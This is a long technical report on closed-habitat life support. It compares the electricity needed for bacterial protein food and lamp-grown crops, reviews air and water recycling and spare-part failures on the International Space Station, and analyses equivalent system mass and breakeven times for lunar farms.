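An electrolyser splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Pumps feed the hydrogen, carbon dioxide and some of the oxygen into a tank where the bacteria grow in water with ammonia and mineral salts. The bacteria react part of the hydrogen with the oxygen and use the energy to build carbon dioxide into new cells, through the same reactions that plants use. A centrifuge then removes most of the water, and a dryer turns the cells into powder.

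Alvarado, García Martínez and colleagues (2020), in *Food in space from hydrogen oxidizing bacteria*, give an average chemical formula for the cells. With that formula, the whole process comes to:

4.09 CO₂ + 2.43 H₂O + 0.76 NH₃ → C₄.₀₉H₇.₁₃O₁.₈₉N₀.₇₆ + 4.36 O₂

Making 1 kg of dry bacterial cells releases about 1.4 kg more oxygen than the bacteria use. For someone living on 670 g of cells a day, that is nearly 1 kg of oxygen, about as much as a person consumes daily. The electricity that makes the food also renews the air, as it does with crops, but the bacteria leave no straw to recycle.

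### Electricity for each step

Alvarado and colleagues calculated what it would take to feed a crew of five on a three-year space mission. They treated the bacteria as the crew's only food, to allow a fair comparison with other methods, although they expected real crews to eat a mixture. Their estimate for each kilogram of dry cells is:

| Step | Electricity (kWh per kg) |
|---|---|
| Splitting water | 19.4 |
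| Running the tank | 1.5–4.5 |
| Capturing carbon dioxide | 1.45 |
| Centrifuging | 0.02–0.76 |
| Drying | 4.4–11.3 |
| **Total** | **26.8–37.5** |

The paper prints the upper figure for drying as 10.3, but its inputs give 11.3, which also fits the total. Most of the electricity goes into making hydrogen. The bacteria need 0.394 kg of hydrogen per kilogram of cells, and the electrolyser is 80% efficient, like the one on the space station.

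If the cells contain 4.78 kcal per gram, 15 to 21% of the electricity becomes food, and each astronaut needs 0.76 kW. That energy content is probably too high, because it comes from a product made with methane-eating bacteria. ESA describes Solein, a powder of hydrogen-oxidising bacteria from the Finnish company Solar Foods, as about 65% protein, 8% fat, 15% fibre and 5% minerals. At 4 kcal per gram of protein, 9 for fat and 2 for fibre, Solein provides about 3.6 kcal per gram, which lowers the efficiency to between 11 and 16%. Supplying 2,438 kcal a day, as the crops on Miyajima's lunar farm do, would take 0.75 to 1.05 kW.

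Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021), in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*, reach a similar result from the efficiency of each step. Electrolysis stores 70% of its electricity in hydrogen, and the bacteria store 32% of the hydrogen's energy in their cells. About a third of all the electricity goes to supporting work, such as cooling the tank, making nutrients and capturing carbon dioxide from outdoor air. The overall efficiency is:

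0.70 × 0.32 × 0.665 = 0.149, or 15%

For human food, Leger and colleagues add a step that keeps only the protein, to remove nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) and so avoid excess uric acid. The protein holds only about 55% of the cells' energy, so the efficiency drops to 8% and producing one person's calories takes 1.4 kW. A sealed habitat could be slightly more efficient, because carbon dioxide is easier to capture from air that people have breathed.

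Silvio Matassa worked on both analyses, so they are not fully independent. Leger and colleagues took the growth efficiency from laboratory experiments because they lacked data from industrial facilities.

Their land figures show that calories are much harder to supply than protein. One hectare of solar farm in a sunny region could produce 15 tonnes of bacterial protein a year. That would meet the protein needs of about 520 people at 80 g a day each, but the full calorie needs of only 67, or one person per 150 m². Powering the lamps to grow one person's wheat would take about 500 m² of solar farm. Growing that wheat in an average field would take 640 m², at the yields that Leger and colleagues list.

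### The claim of a hundredfold saving

Nord and Bryson claim that making food with bacteria takes 100 to 1,000 times less energy, volume and water than growing crops. They calculate that bacteria turn 39% of electricity into food and lamp-grown crops turn 0.4%, a ratio of about 100.

The 39% efficiency comes from a calculation for bacteria fed on methane from a Sabatier reactor. Nord and Bryson assume that each kilogram of methane yields a kilogram of cells. Making a kilogram of methane takes half a kilogram of hydrogen, only half of which ends up in the methane. At 57 kWh per kilogram of hydrogen, that takes about 29 kWh. Nord and Bryson give 14 kWh, which seems to count only the hydrogen that ends up in the methane. They then give 11 kWh per kilogram of cells, although at their assumed yield this should equal the figure for methane. With 29 kWh, the efficiency is 15%, in line with the other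 estimates.

Their figure for crops is too low, as discussed earlier, since Bugbee and Salisbury's wheat would turn 2.2% of the electricity for current lamps into food. The saving is therefore about sevenfold for whole bacterial cells and less than fourfold for purified protein:

| Food | Share of electricity that becomes food | Electric power for 2,438 kcal a day (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Methane-eating bacteria, as Nord and Bryson calculate | 39% | 0.3 |
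| The same, counting all the hydrogen | 15% | 0.8 |
| Hydrogen-oxidising bacteria, Alvarado and colleagues' inputs and Solein's food energy | 11–16% | 0.75–1.05 |
| Hydrogen-oxidising bacteria, whole cells, from Leger and colleagues' figures | 15% | 0.8 |
| Hydrogen-oxidising bacteria, protein only, from Leger and colleagues' figures | 8% | 1.4 |
| Wheat in bright light, current lamps | 2.2% | 5.3 |

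The wheat figure excludes pumps and cooling, which would raise it to about 8 kW, so the real advantage of bacteria may be larger.

Nord and Bryson also cite a life-cycle analysis that found 15 kWh per kilogram for hydrogen-oxidising bacteria, which would roughly halve the power needed. But by Alvarado and colleagues' figures, the hydrogen the bacteria consume contains slightly more energy than that, even before any losses in the electrolyser. The lower figure could be right only if the bacteria used hydrogen much more efficiently than those figures imply.

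The claim is better supported for volume. Nord and Bryson describe a 1,500 m³ tank that produced 50,000 to 60,000 tonnes of bacterial animal feed a year. Each cubic metre yielded at least 340,000 kcal a day, compared with 80 to 240 kcal for hydroponic staple crops. That is well over 1,000 times as much, but Nord and Bryson report only 70 to 200 times because they compare the tank's hourly output with the crops' daily output. Electrolysers and dryers also take up room, but the tank that Alvarado and colleagues designed for five people holds only 62 litres.

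Saving water is a weaker reason to choose bacteria over crops in a sealed habitat. Crops need far more water at any one time, but the habitat can recover most of it from the air.

All these estimates are still far above metabolic power. Bacterial food takes 6 to 12 times as much electricity as the energy it contains. Even with a perfect electrolyser, the bacteria would lose 68% of the hydrogen's energy as heat, so producing 2,438 kcal of whole cells a day would take at least 370 watts.

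### Acetic acid and chemical synthesis

Some bacteria can take electrons directly from an electrode and use them to turn carbon dioxide into acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. This is called microbial electrosynthesis. In *Food production in space from CO2 using microbial electrosynthesis*, Alvarado, García Martínez and colleagues estimate that the process could turn 19.8% of electricity into food energy and feed five astronauts with 3.45 kW, or 0.69 kW each. They took the production rates from laboratory reactors and assumed that the bacteria make only acetic acid.

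The result is useful for comparing efficiencies, but it doesn't describe a possible diet. Each astronaut would have to consume about 800 g of pure acetic acid a day, the amount in about 16 litres of vinegar. Feeding the acid to other microbes would be more realistic, but that step would lose part of the energy.

Chemists could also try to make food without using any living things. Alvarado and colleagues mention this as a subject for later study but give no efficiency for it. Methanol is poisonous, but it can serve as a rough guide because factories can make it from hydrogen and carbon dioxide. Leger and colleagues estimate that this route stores 55% of the electrical energy in the methanol. If chemists could make edible fats and sugars as efficiently, a person's food would take about 215 watts of electricity. That is optimistic, because fats and sugars are much more complex than methanol.

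### Solein and the space experiment

Solar Foods already makes Solein outside the laboratory, in Factory 01, which Protein Production Technology's *Solar Foods progresses toward Solein approval in the European market* (2025) calls the company's first commercial-scale plant. The company has launched ice cream and desserts containing Solein in Singapore and a protein powder in the United States, according to FoodBev Media's *Solar Foods receives positive EFSA scientific opinion for novel air protein ingredient*.

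In November 2026 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that Solein is safe as a protein ingredient in selected foods. The European Commission should vote on approval within seven to nine months, according to Protein Report's *21st.BIO seeks EU clearance for microbial milk protein* (2026). A second factory, supported by €77.8 million of Finnish public money, is still being planned, according to FoodBev Media's *Solar Foods secures €77.8m public funding package to advance commercial-scale Solein production*.

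ESA's HOBI-WAN project, which began in November 2025, will test whether the process also works in weightlessness, using a small reactor on the space station. The contractor, OHB, is working with Solar Foods on a box that holds three separate experiments and fits in a standard storage locker. Special cartridges have to inject the gases without letting liquid escape, and mixtures of hydrogen and oxygen can explode. ESA's *Protein Out of Thin Air* (2025) sets out eight months of work on a ground model, which would have ended around July 2026, before OHB builds, tests and launches the flight equipment.

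HOBI-WAN will take its gases from storage tanks, so it won't test whether the bacteria can live on a crew's own carbon dioxide. But it will use urea as the source of nitrogen. If that works with urea from urine, a habitat could return most of its nitrogen to food without the nitrifying bacteria that MELiSSA relies on. *Protein without farms* compares the genome of the Solein strain with that of *Cupriavidus necator*, the other leading species, and reports that only the Solein strain has the genes to take nitrogen from the air.

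Bacteria are also easier to replace than crops if something goes wrong. Nord and Bryson point out that operators can empty and sterilise a contaminated tank and have it producing again within hours, while a failed crop takes months to replace. A crew can keep freeze-dried bacteria in reserve.

### Why bacteria are not yet a staple

NASA funded studies of hydrogen-oxidising bacteria as food in the 1960s. Rats and people at first seemed to tolerate the bacteria well, but the human volunteers developed digestive trouble, and research largely stopped. Nord and Bryson attribute the trouble to the nucleic acids in the bacteria. A 1974 patent describes removing these by heating the cells for five minutes in acidified alcohol.

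Solein is made of dried whole cells, and regulators have assessed it only as an ingredient. ACNFP's *Xanthobacter sp. SoF1 Cells Further Information* records that in November 2025 the British committee on novel foods was still considering its uric acid, iron and manganese content and the quality of its protein. Toxicity tests had found no harm even at the highest dose, which is reassuring for people who eat Solein in noodles or soup but doesn't show that anyone could live on it.

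Someone who got 2,438 kcal a day from Solein alone would eat about 670 g of powder. It would contain roughly 100 g of fibre and 440 g of protein, six times as much protein as Biosphere 2's first crew ate. Protein would supply 72% of the calories, while American dietary guidelines recommend at most 35%. The body has to turn the surplus nitrogen into urea, and people who eat too much protein for long become ill. Bacteria also generally lack vitamin C and some essential fats, though small supplements could provide these.

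The excess protein greatly reduces the energy saving available today. In a diet of Solein and wheat, where protein supplies 14% of the wheat's calories, Solein can provide only about 36% of total calories if protein is to stay at 35%. The wheat would then take 3.4 kW and the Solein about 0.3 kW, for a total of 3.7 kW, which is 30% less than the 5.3 kW for wheat alone. This diet still includes 240 g of Solein a day, which may contain too much nucleic acid without further processing.

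Getting close to 1 kW per person would require a way to make fat and carbohydrate as efficiently as the bacteria make protein. Other microbes or chemical synthesis might provide one, and the figures for acetic acid and methanol suggest that energy would not be the main obstacle. About 1 kW is therefore a plausible estimate for food made with near-term technology, slightly below the 1.2 to 2.4 kW that even ideal crops would need. But it combines separate estimates for each step, and no crew has tested the diet it assumes. The best estimate for food that people are known to be able to live on remains the 4 to 5 kW needed to light wheat and other crops.

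## The space station: recycled air and water with delivered food

The International Space Station recycles air and water but imports all its food instead of growing it. In November 2025 the station reached 25 years of continuous occupation, according to AIAA's *25 Years of the International Space Station* (2026). No crew on the ground has lived in a sealed habitat for even a tenth as long, and the station's crew can't let in outside air if theirs goes bad. The station therefore gives the best evidence of what it takes to keep life-support machines running for decades, although it has received parts and advice from Earth throughout.

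### Air

Carbon dioxide is the most urgent problem. *Design and Analysis of a Flexible, Reliable Deep Space Life Support System*, by Jones, gives the example of three people in a small habitat with 100 kg of air. If nothing removed their carbon dioxide, it would reach 3% in one day, enough to cause breathing problems, and 6% in two. Oxygen would take two days to fall from 21% to 17%, the level at which people start to perform worse.

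The station's scrubbers blow cabin air through beds of porous material that trap carbon dioxide. While one bed fills, the scrubber heats another and opens it to a vacuum to release the gas, and then the two beds swap roles. *International Space Station as a Testbed for Exploration Environmental Control and Life* (Ridley, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes two newer scrubbers that NASA has been testing alongside the older pair. A failed controller card put one of the new scrubbers out of action for more than a year, and the older machines took over.

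The electrolyser in the American part of the station can make 9.25 kg of oxygen a day, enough for nearly 11 people, according to *Status of the Advanced Oxygen Generation Assembly* (Takada, Williams and colleagues, 2025). It made 14.6 tonnes from 2007 to April 2025, an average of 2.2 kg a day, enough for two or three people. A Russian electrolyser and tanks of oxygen from Earth help supply the rest.

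The Sabatier reactor, described earlier, can return about half of the water that electrolysis uses. But the station's reactor failed in October 2017, and without one the station vents the carbon dioxide into space and recovers none of its oxygen. The station then loses about 180 kg of water per person per year. In 2024, NASA expected delivery of a redesigned reactor in early 2026. NASA was also developing a device to split the reactor's waste methane into carbon and hydrogen, so the reactor could treat more of the carbon dioxide.

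### Water

About two thirds of the waste water is moisture that people breathe out or sweat, which condenses on cold surfaces in the air conditioning. Urine is harder to recycle. The toilet adds chromium trioxide and an acid, which stop microbes from turning the urea into ammonia. A still then evaporates the urine at low pressure in a spinning drum. A compressor squeezes the vapour so that it condenses on the other side of the drum's wall, and the heat this releases evaporates more urine.

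*Status of ISS Water Management and Recovery* (Williamson, Wilson and Gleich, 2022) reports that the still recovers 87% of the water from urine collected in the American part of the station. It recovers only 70% from Russian urine because the Russian toilets use sulphuric acid, which helps calcium sulphate form. Calcium sulphate deposits ruined a still in 2010.

The remaining brine goes into a bag whose membrane lets water vapour through. Warm air dries the brine, and the vapour joins the moisture in the cabin. In a 2023 update with the same title, Williamson, Wilson and colleagues estimate that 305 litres of brine gave back about 260 litres of water, or 85%. Together, the two steps therefore recover:

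87% + (13% × 85%) = 98%

The condensed moisture and distilled urine then pass through filters and a bed of absorbent and resin. A hot reactor oxidises the remaining organic compounds, and a last bed adds iodine to keep microbes from growing. In the year to February 2022, this equipment produced about 7,500 litres of drinkable water.

NASA announced in 2023 that the station could recover 98% of its water. Before the brine drier arrived, it could recover 93 to 94%, according to NASA's Gaskill. The 98% is what the machines can achieve. The average over the year was probably lower, because the urine still left 955 kg of brine in 2022, about three times as much as the drier treated between February 2022 and mid-2023.

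### Electricity for air and water

Recycling air and water takes much less electricity than growing food under lamps. In ground tests, the oxygen generator's cells run at about 1.7 volts. At that voltage, making a kilogram of oxygen takes 5.7 kWh, so supplying one person with 0.85 kg a day takes about 200 watts.

Distilling urine takes even less power. In 2022 the still processed 4.2 tonnes of treated urine while an average of eight people lived on the station, or about 1.4 kg per person per day. Evaporating that much would take 40 watts per person without heat recovery.

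Scrubbers, fans, pumps and controls use additional electricity. Even if they used twice as much as these two steps combined, recycling air and water would take only about 0.7 kW per person, compared with the 4 to 5 kW needed to light crops. The 0.7 kW figure is a rough estimate because the power for the other equipment is a guess.

### What wears out

The machines need frequent repairs. The table gives examples from Takada and colleagues, Williamson and colleagues, and *International Space Station (ISS) Environmental Control and Life Support (ECLS) System Overview* (Balistreri, Van Keuren and colleagues, 2024), which covers the events of 2023.

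| Part | Reason for replacement | Time in service |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed unit containing the electrolysis cells | Thinning membranes | 6, 5 and 3 years |
| Filter in the oxygen generator's water loop | Fills with fluoride from the cells | 527 days |
| Hydrogen sensor in the oxygen line | Readings drift | 201 days |
| Hot reactor in the water processor | Leaking seals | Usually about 2 years, once about 1 year |
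| Absorbent bed in the water processor | Fills with contaminants | About 19 months |
| Two separators that collect condensed water | Sticking valves | 2 years each, instead of the intended 5 |

The electrolysis unit weighs 136 kg and is sealed. The crew can't open it in orbit, so they must replace the whole unit if any part inside fails. Three of these units wore out between 2010 and 2024, an average of 29 kg a year. Takada and colleagues suspect that the latest unit wore out faster because a larger crew needed more oxygen. NASA's new version has two smaller housings that the crew can open. A 2019 study estimated that replacing individual components would save 280 kg of spares on a three-year mission.

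One failure often causes another. In 2023 a valve in a carbon dioxide scrubber stuck halfway and cut off the blower's air, which destroyed the blower. The crew fitted a used one, but it did not start, probably because ground testing had damaged its sensors. A third blower worked. The year before, a rubber seal came loose in the toilet and blocked the flow of the chemicals that treat the urine. The crew replaced the pump twice before they found the seal, and ended up installing the last spare in the American part of the station, as Balistreri and Cover (2023) report in an earlier edition of the overview.

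Upgraded parts have also failed. A new reactor for the water processor leaked within four days because its metal seals did not fit their grooves. A new vacuum pump for the urine distiller failed in October 2023 after being in use since August.

The overviews list individual faults but give no yearly totals for spares or repair time. The sealed electrolysis units used to make oxygen come to about 11 kg per person per year. Urine filters and treatment chemicals add 15 kg, at the rates Lynch and colleagues give. The total must be considerably higher, because these figures leave out the scrubbers, the water processor and most of the pumps.

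Some jobs take much more crew time than others. When the oxygen generator's electrolysis cells began to fail in September 2024, with 12 people on board, the generator was off for three days while the crew flushed the pipes and replaced the unit. Moving the whole generator to another module in 2022 took two full days of crew time and several years of planning.

### Why the stock of spares grows

A longer mission needs more spares because more parts fail, but the stock also has to cover bad luck. Suppose a part fails at random, on average once every five years, and nobody can deliver another. The probability that a given number of failures occurs follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the number of spares needed:

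| Mission length | Expected failures | Spares for a 99% chance of having enough | Spares for a 99.99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 years | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 70 years | 14 | 23 | 30 |

The last column matters because a habitat depends on many different parts. If it had 100 kinds of essential parts and a 99% chance of having enough of each, the chance of having enough of them all would be 37%. With a 99.99% chance for each, the overall chance would be 99%.

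The number of spares needed rises more slowly than the length of the mission, because random variation in failures partly averages out over time. Supplying many habitats from one store reduces the spares needed per habitat for the same reason. But the calculation depends on knowing the failure rate, which is hard to estimate from a few failures, and on spares staying usable.

In March 2021 the station crew tried to replace the oxygen generator's pump, but both spares on board failed to start. They had been stored full of water for about ten years, and a nickel coating in their connectors had corroded and left deposits that jammed the gears. The crew put the old pump back, and NASA sent two more. Balistreri and colleagues conclude that the best way to keep such pumps usable is to run them in the machine. A stock of spares for 70 years would therefore need testing and occasional replacement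 even if nothing broke.

### When a tank is safer than a machine

Jones argued in 2012 that these failures weaken the case for recycling on long trips. A crew could survive about three days without new oxygen and about two without carbon dioxide removal or drinking water. Jones therefore set a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance that a life-support failure would kill the crew over the mission. Longer missions need more reliable machines or more backups to stay within that limit.

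Backup recyclers lengthen the breakeven time, the mission length after which recycling equipment weighs less than the supplies it replaces. Suppose a water recycler for four people weighs 1 tonne and has a 1 in 10 chance of failing beyond repair during a mission. Four people need 14 kg of water a day for drinking and food, so one recycler weighs as much as 71 days of stored water. If failures are independent, cutting the risk to 1 in 1,000 takes three recyclers, which triples the breakeven time. The real risk could be higher, because identical machines may share a fault, as the spare pumps did.

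Storage tanks can leak, but they have few parts that can fail. Jones's preferred design stores enough oxygen, carbon dioxide absorber and drinking water for the whole mission, and recycles water for washing and other uses. If the recycler failed, the crew would have to stop washing, but they would survive. He estimates that this design weighs half as much as storing everything. It is also better than relying on several recyclers, except on missions beyond Mars. Jones adds that lighter and more reliable recyclers could change the result.

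Jones (2015) finds that recycling costs much less than resupply for a long-lived space station or Moon base, because emergency deliveries can make up for breakdowns, but that the two cost about the same on a trip to Mars. The International Space Station uses both recycling and resupply. It keeps at least 818 litres of drinking water in reserve, enough for eight people to drink and prepare food for about 29 days.

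Storage is also practical for a habitat on Earth, where weight hardly matters. At Jones's rate of 3.52 kg a day, the water one person needs for drinking and food over 70 years would weigh 90 tonnes and fit in a cube 4.5 m on a side. An operator could keep several years' worth of water in reserve for each person, which would allow time for almost any repair.

### What still comes from Earth

Food is the largest regular delivery that recycling hasn't reduced. Lynch and colleagues put it at 2.39 kg per person per day with packaging, or 872 kg a year. Seven people would need 6.1 tonnes a year. *Keeping wastewater flowing into tomorrow's coffee* (2025) reports that a Russian Progress ship brought 3 tons of supplies in July 2025, so a year's food would fill about two such ships. Growing the food on board would save most of that weight, but it would raise electricity use several times over and require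 maintaining a farm as well as the machines.

The station also depends on people on the ground. Engineers there watch the voltage of each electrolysis cell, adjust the limits at which machines shut down, and take failed parts apart to find the cause. They identified the thinning membranes only after a failed unit came back to Earth. The crew can also return quickly. AP's *SpaceX Crew Launch* (2026) reports that four astronauts came home ahead of schedule in January 2026, in NASA's first medical evacuation in 65 years of human spaceflight.

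Weightlessness also makes upkeep harder than it would be on Earth. Water does not settle below air, so many of the machines need spinning separators to keep the two apart. Ridley and colleagues mention a separator with no moving parts that worked in ground tests and could suit a base on a planet.

Limits on weight and space also shorten the life of some parts. NASA's new filter for the oxygen generator's water loop holds about five times as much resin as the old one, and its designers expect it to last three years instead of 527 days. A habitat on Earth could use large filters and heavy, accessible machines, but it would still need new membranes, sensors and circuit cards, which the station gets from factories on the ground.

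## Comparing systems by equivalent system mass

NASA compares systems as different as the space station's machines and a farm under lamps by converting everything each system needs into kilograms and adding it up. The total, called the equivalent system mass (ESM), estimates how much a rocket would have to carry, which is a rough guide to launch cost.

*Equivalent Mass versus Life Cycle Cost for Life Support Technology Selection* (Jones, 2003) traces a simpler version of equivalent system mass (ESM) back to the Apollo programme. Alan Drysdale and colleagues added crew time in 1992, and the present name dates from 1998. *Towards an extension of equivalent system mass for human exploration missions* (Ho, Makrygiorgos and colleagues, 2022) says ESM remains the standard measure for comparing life-support technologies.

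### The formula

For a mission lasting D years, the formula is:

ESM = M + (V × v) + (P × p) + (C × c) + (T × D × t) + (S × D)

- M is the mass of the equipment in kilograms.
- V is the pressurised volume in cubic metres, and v is the mass of the shell that encloses each cubic metre.
- P is the electric power in kilowatts, and p is the mass of power plant per kilowatt.
- C is the heat to be removed in kilowatts, and c is the mass of radiators and other cooling equipment per kilowatt.
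- T is the crew's working time in hours per year, and t is the number of kilograms that stand for one hour.
- S is the mass of supplies and spare parts per year.

The factors v, p and c assign each machine a share of the mass of equipment that serves the whole habitat. *Advanced Life Support Research and Technology Development Metric* (Hanford, 2004) gives the example of a nuclear power plant that weighs 8,708 kg and delivers 100 kW. Each kilowatt that a machine uses therefore adds 87 kg to its ESM. The factor for crew time is harder to justify because an hour of work has no mass.

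Some versions of equivalent system mass multiply the whole sum by a location factor, the starting mass needed to deliver each kilogram to its destination. Jones estimates that landing 1 kg on the Moon or Mars takes about 20 kg in low Earth orbit, most of it propellant.

### One person's crops on the Moon

Miyajima's lunar farm has 80.2 m² of crops per person. For each square metre, the design needs 26.6 kg of equipment, 0.96 kW of power and 0.41 kW of cooling. With all the crops in a single layer, they take up 267 m³. The ESM before labour and supplies is:

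| | Amount | Factor | ESM (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 2,133 kg | 1 | 2,133 |
| Volume | 267 m³ | 9.16 kg per m³ | 2,446 |
| Power | 77.0 kW | 76 kg per kW | 5,851 |
| Cooling | 32.9 kW | 102 kg per kW | 3,354 |
| **Total** | | | **13,784** |

Power and cooling make up two thirds of the 13.8 tonnes. The lamps, pumps, shelves and other equipment account for only about 15%.

The power figure is probably too high, because the power plant could be sized for the average of about 37 kW if the lamps over different crops ran at different times. The cooling figure is too low, because it leaves out most of the lamps' heat. Correcting both brings the total to about 11 tonnes, and today's lamps would reduce it to between 9 and 10 tonnes.

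Miyajima gives a higher figure for the crops, 90.1 tonnes for six people, or 15.0 tonnes per person. That figure includes the inflatable shell twice, once as equipment and once through the volume factor. Counting the shell only once lowers it to 12.6 tonnes per person. Most of the remaining difference from 13.8 tonnes arises because the study uses a smaller volume and scales the pumps and fans by floor area.

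The same crops would have a very different ESM elsewhere. Berliner, Makrygiorgos and Hill, in *Extension of Equivalent System Mass for Human Exploration Missions on Mars*, a 2021 preprint, list factors for the surface of Mars and for the journey there. Applying them to the lunar crops gives:

| Location | Shell (kg per m³) | Power (kg per kW) | Cooling (kg per kW) | ESM per person (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
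| Moon | 9.16 | 76 | 102 | 13.8 |
| Surface of Mars | 9.16 | 228 | 145 | 26.9 |
| Spacecraft to Mars | 133.8 | 136 | 50 | 50.0 |

These totals leave out the location factor. They differ almost fourfold, although the crops, the lamps and the food they produce are identical.

### When a farm breaks even with deliveries

Miyajima compared five systems for a crew of six on the Moon. One has no recycling, and another recycles air and water much as the space station does. The other three grow most of the food and differ in whether the rice and soybeans grow in one, two or three layers. Miyajima assumed that the base uses nuclear power, that it makes its own water, oxygen and nitrogen from lunar materials, and that machines do 90% of the farm work.

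| System | Initial ESM (tonnes) | Added each year (tonnes) | Days to beat no recycling | Days to beat station-type recycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recycling | 2.1 | 16.3 | – | – |
| Station-type recycling | 3.6 | 10.3 | About 95 | – |
| Farm, one layer | 93.0 | 7.0 | 3,600 | Over 4,000 |
| Farm, two layers | 69.4 | 5.0 | 2,200 | Over 4,000 |
| Farm, three layers | 61.5 | 4.5 | 1,850 | 3,650 |

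The breakeven time is the extra initial ESM divided by the yearly saving. For the three-layer farm and station-type recycling, this is:

(61.5 − 3.6) ÷ (10.3 − 4.5) = 10 years

By the same calculation, the two-layer farm would break even after about 12 years and the single-layer farm after about 27. Recycling air and water breaks even after about three months. If the shell is counted only once, the three-layer farm breaks even after about nine years and the two-layer farm after just under eleven.

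Comparing mass alone would make the farms look much better. The three-layer farm and its supplies weigh less than the station-type system and its supplies after 750 days, and the two-layer farm after 900. The power plant and radiators account for most of the difference between breaking even in two years and in ten.

Even with a three-layer farm, the base needs 3.4 tonnes of supplies a year. Only 149 kg of this is food from Earth, and 339 kg is spare parts for the farm. Clothes, wipes and miscellaneous household goods make up 2.1 tonnes, and supplies for spacewalks another 0.8 tonnes. People living on Earth would not need the spacewalk supplies, and could probably do without some of the household goods.

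### How much labour matters

Miyajima estimates that the farm would take 13 hours of work per square metre per year without automation and 1.3 hours with 90% automation. The study omits the calculation of the labour factor, but its totals imply that each hour of work in the three-layer design adds about 3 kg to the ESM. This is the system's initial ESM divided by roughly 20,000 hours, the time six people can work in a year.

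With that method, and with the value of an hour held constant for each design, the time needed to break even with station-type recycling changes as follows:

| Share of farm work automated | Two layers (years) | Three layers (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 9 |
| 90% | 12 | 10 |
| 80% | 15 | 11 |
| 70% | 20 | 13 |
| 50% | 52 | 18 |
| None | Never | Effectively never |

Working the three-layer farm entirely by hand would add about 6.4 tonnes a year, cancelling nearly all the savings on food and water. Miyajima also finds that the two-layer farm is much more sensitive to automation than the three-layer one.

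That difference is partly an artefact, because the study scales labour by floor area. In its estimate, stacking the rice and soybeans on three shelves cuts the farm work by about 60%, although the crew has just as many plants to sow and harvest. If labour depended on planted area instead, the three-layer farm would take about 13 years to break even at 90% automation. Without automation, each person would spend about 20 hours a week on the crops. Biosphere 2's first crew spent 16.5 hours a week growing and processing crops, so 20 hours is realistic for people who have little else to do.

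Jones objects to including crew time at all. The usual method assumes that the crew is short of time and would otherwise be doing science. The equivalent mass it assigns to labour also rises towards infinity as the work approaches the total time available. He argues that if the crew has spare time, their labour should add nothing to the total. People whom an outside agent wanted only to keep alive would probably have spare time, so the results for full automation would apply to them even if they did all the farming themselves.

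### Other breakeven estimates

Other analysts agree that recycling air and water soon pays off but disagree about growing food. *Breakeven Mission Durations for Physicochemical Recycling to Replace Direct Supply Life Support* (Jones, 2007) finds that direct supply is cheapest for brief missions and physicochemical recycling for longer ones. *Comparison of Bioregenerative and Physical/Chemical Life Support Systems* (Jones, 2006) concludes that growing food costs much more than physicochemical life support, even on missions lasting several years. Jones attributes this to the farm's high initial cost and calls past efforts to develop such systems "surprisingly impractical".

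Drysdale (2005), in *Equivalencies and Applicability of Advanced Life Support Technologies to Exploration Missions*, is more optimistic, estimating that bioregenerative life support can be cost-effective on missions of around 1,000 days, depending on the conversion factors. He recommended factors for equipment he expected between 2020 and 2030, and warned that the savings would require advances in both life support and its supporting infrastructure.

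Miyajima's three-layer farm would break even in 1,000 days only if its power and cooling added about a tenth as much mass as they do now. Better lamps would achieve part of that reduction. The farm would break even in about five years with current lamps lit in turns, radiators large enough for all the heat, and the shell's mass counted once. Drysdale's estimate is therefore optimistic for this farm, but Miyajima's ten years is too pessimistic for one built today.

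Berliner and colleagues give an example in which growing food saves mass even sooner. For six people who spend 500 days on Mars, growing food reduces the standard ESM of the food system from 143 to 100 tonnes. However, their preprint's totals imply that the growing equipment weighs only about 400 kg. At Miyajima's 26.6 kg per square metre, the equipment for a farm that feeds six would weigh 12.8 tonnes. The farm's power supply would add about 105 tonnes at the preprint's factor for Mars. Berliner and colleagues say they use the example to illustrate their method and make no claim about a specific technology.

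### What ESM leaves out

ESM includes the cost of carrying a machine but not the cost of developing it. Jones notes that the International Space Station cost $30–40 billion to develop and only $3–4 billion to launch. For a five-year mission to the Moon or Mars, he estimates that launch and delivery would account for 38% of the total cost, development for 37%, operations for 20% and early studies for 5%.

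Engineers can also spend money to save mass. Jones imagines a 10 kg pump that costs $1,000 to buy and $1 million to deliver. Redesigning it to weigh 4 kg would be worthwhile even if the new pump cost almost $600,000. Measured by ESM, the lighter pump would be a 60% improvement, even if developing it had used up most of the money saved on delivery.

Development costs also explain why cheaper launches favour deliveries. If the launch cost of every kilogram falls by the same proportion, ESM and its breakeven times stay the same because they are calculated from mass, but the comparison in money changes. Jones puts the development of planetary equipment at about $500,000 per kilogram and its delivery at about $513,500. Food needs hardly any development, so a kilogram of recycling equipment costs about twice as much as a kilogram of food. If delivery became ten times cheaper, the equipment would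 cost about 11 times as much as the food.

In *A New Vision and A More Rational Process*, Jones (2020) says that launch costs have fallen by a factor of 10 to 20. He argues that growing plants in space now costs more than delivering food, and that NASA deliberately designed ESM to favour recycling. The cost argument is plausible for small crews near Earth, but the claim about NASA's intent is harder to reconcile with the results. Farms look worse by ESM than by mass alone, and Jones used ESM in 2006 to argue against them.

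NASA's own use of ESM also gave little weight to the benefits of farms. The agency reported its progress in life support to Congress as a ratio, the ESM of a system with space station technology divided by that of a system with the best new technology. Hanford puts the ratio for 2004 at 2.03 for an orbiting station and 1.62 for a Mars mission. Both calculations left out dry food, so growing more food could not have improved the ratio.

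Reliability is a more serious omission for people whose lives depend on the machines. A designer can add the mass of spares and backup machines to the total, but the formula doesn't require enough of them. A light recycler that often breaks down can therefore score better than a heavy one that rarely does.

Ho and colleagues extend ESM to deal with some of these problems by adding up each stage of a mission separately, with its own conversion factors. In one Mars mission example, sending the surface equipment ahead of the crew reduces the extended ESM by about 35%, but the standard ESM by only 1%. They do not consider their method complete, and it still does not include development costs.

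To account for reliability, Berliner and colleagues suggest adding a penalty based on the chance that a mission fails and has to be repeated. They measure the loss by the experiments the crew could not finish. An agent trying to keep people alive would need to base the penalty on deaths instead, and decide how much equipment it would add to prevent one.

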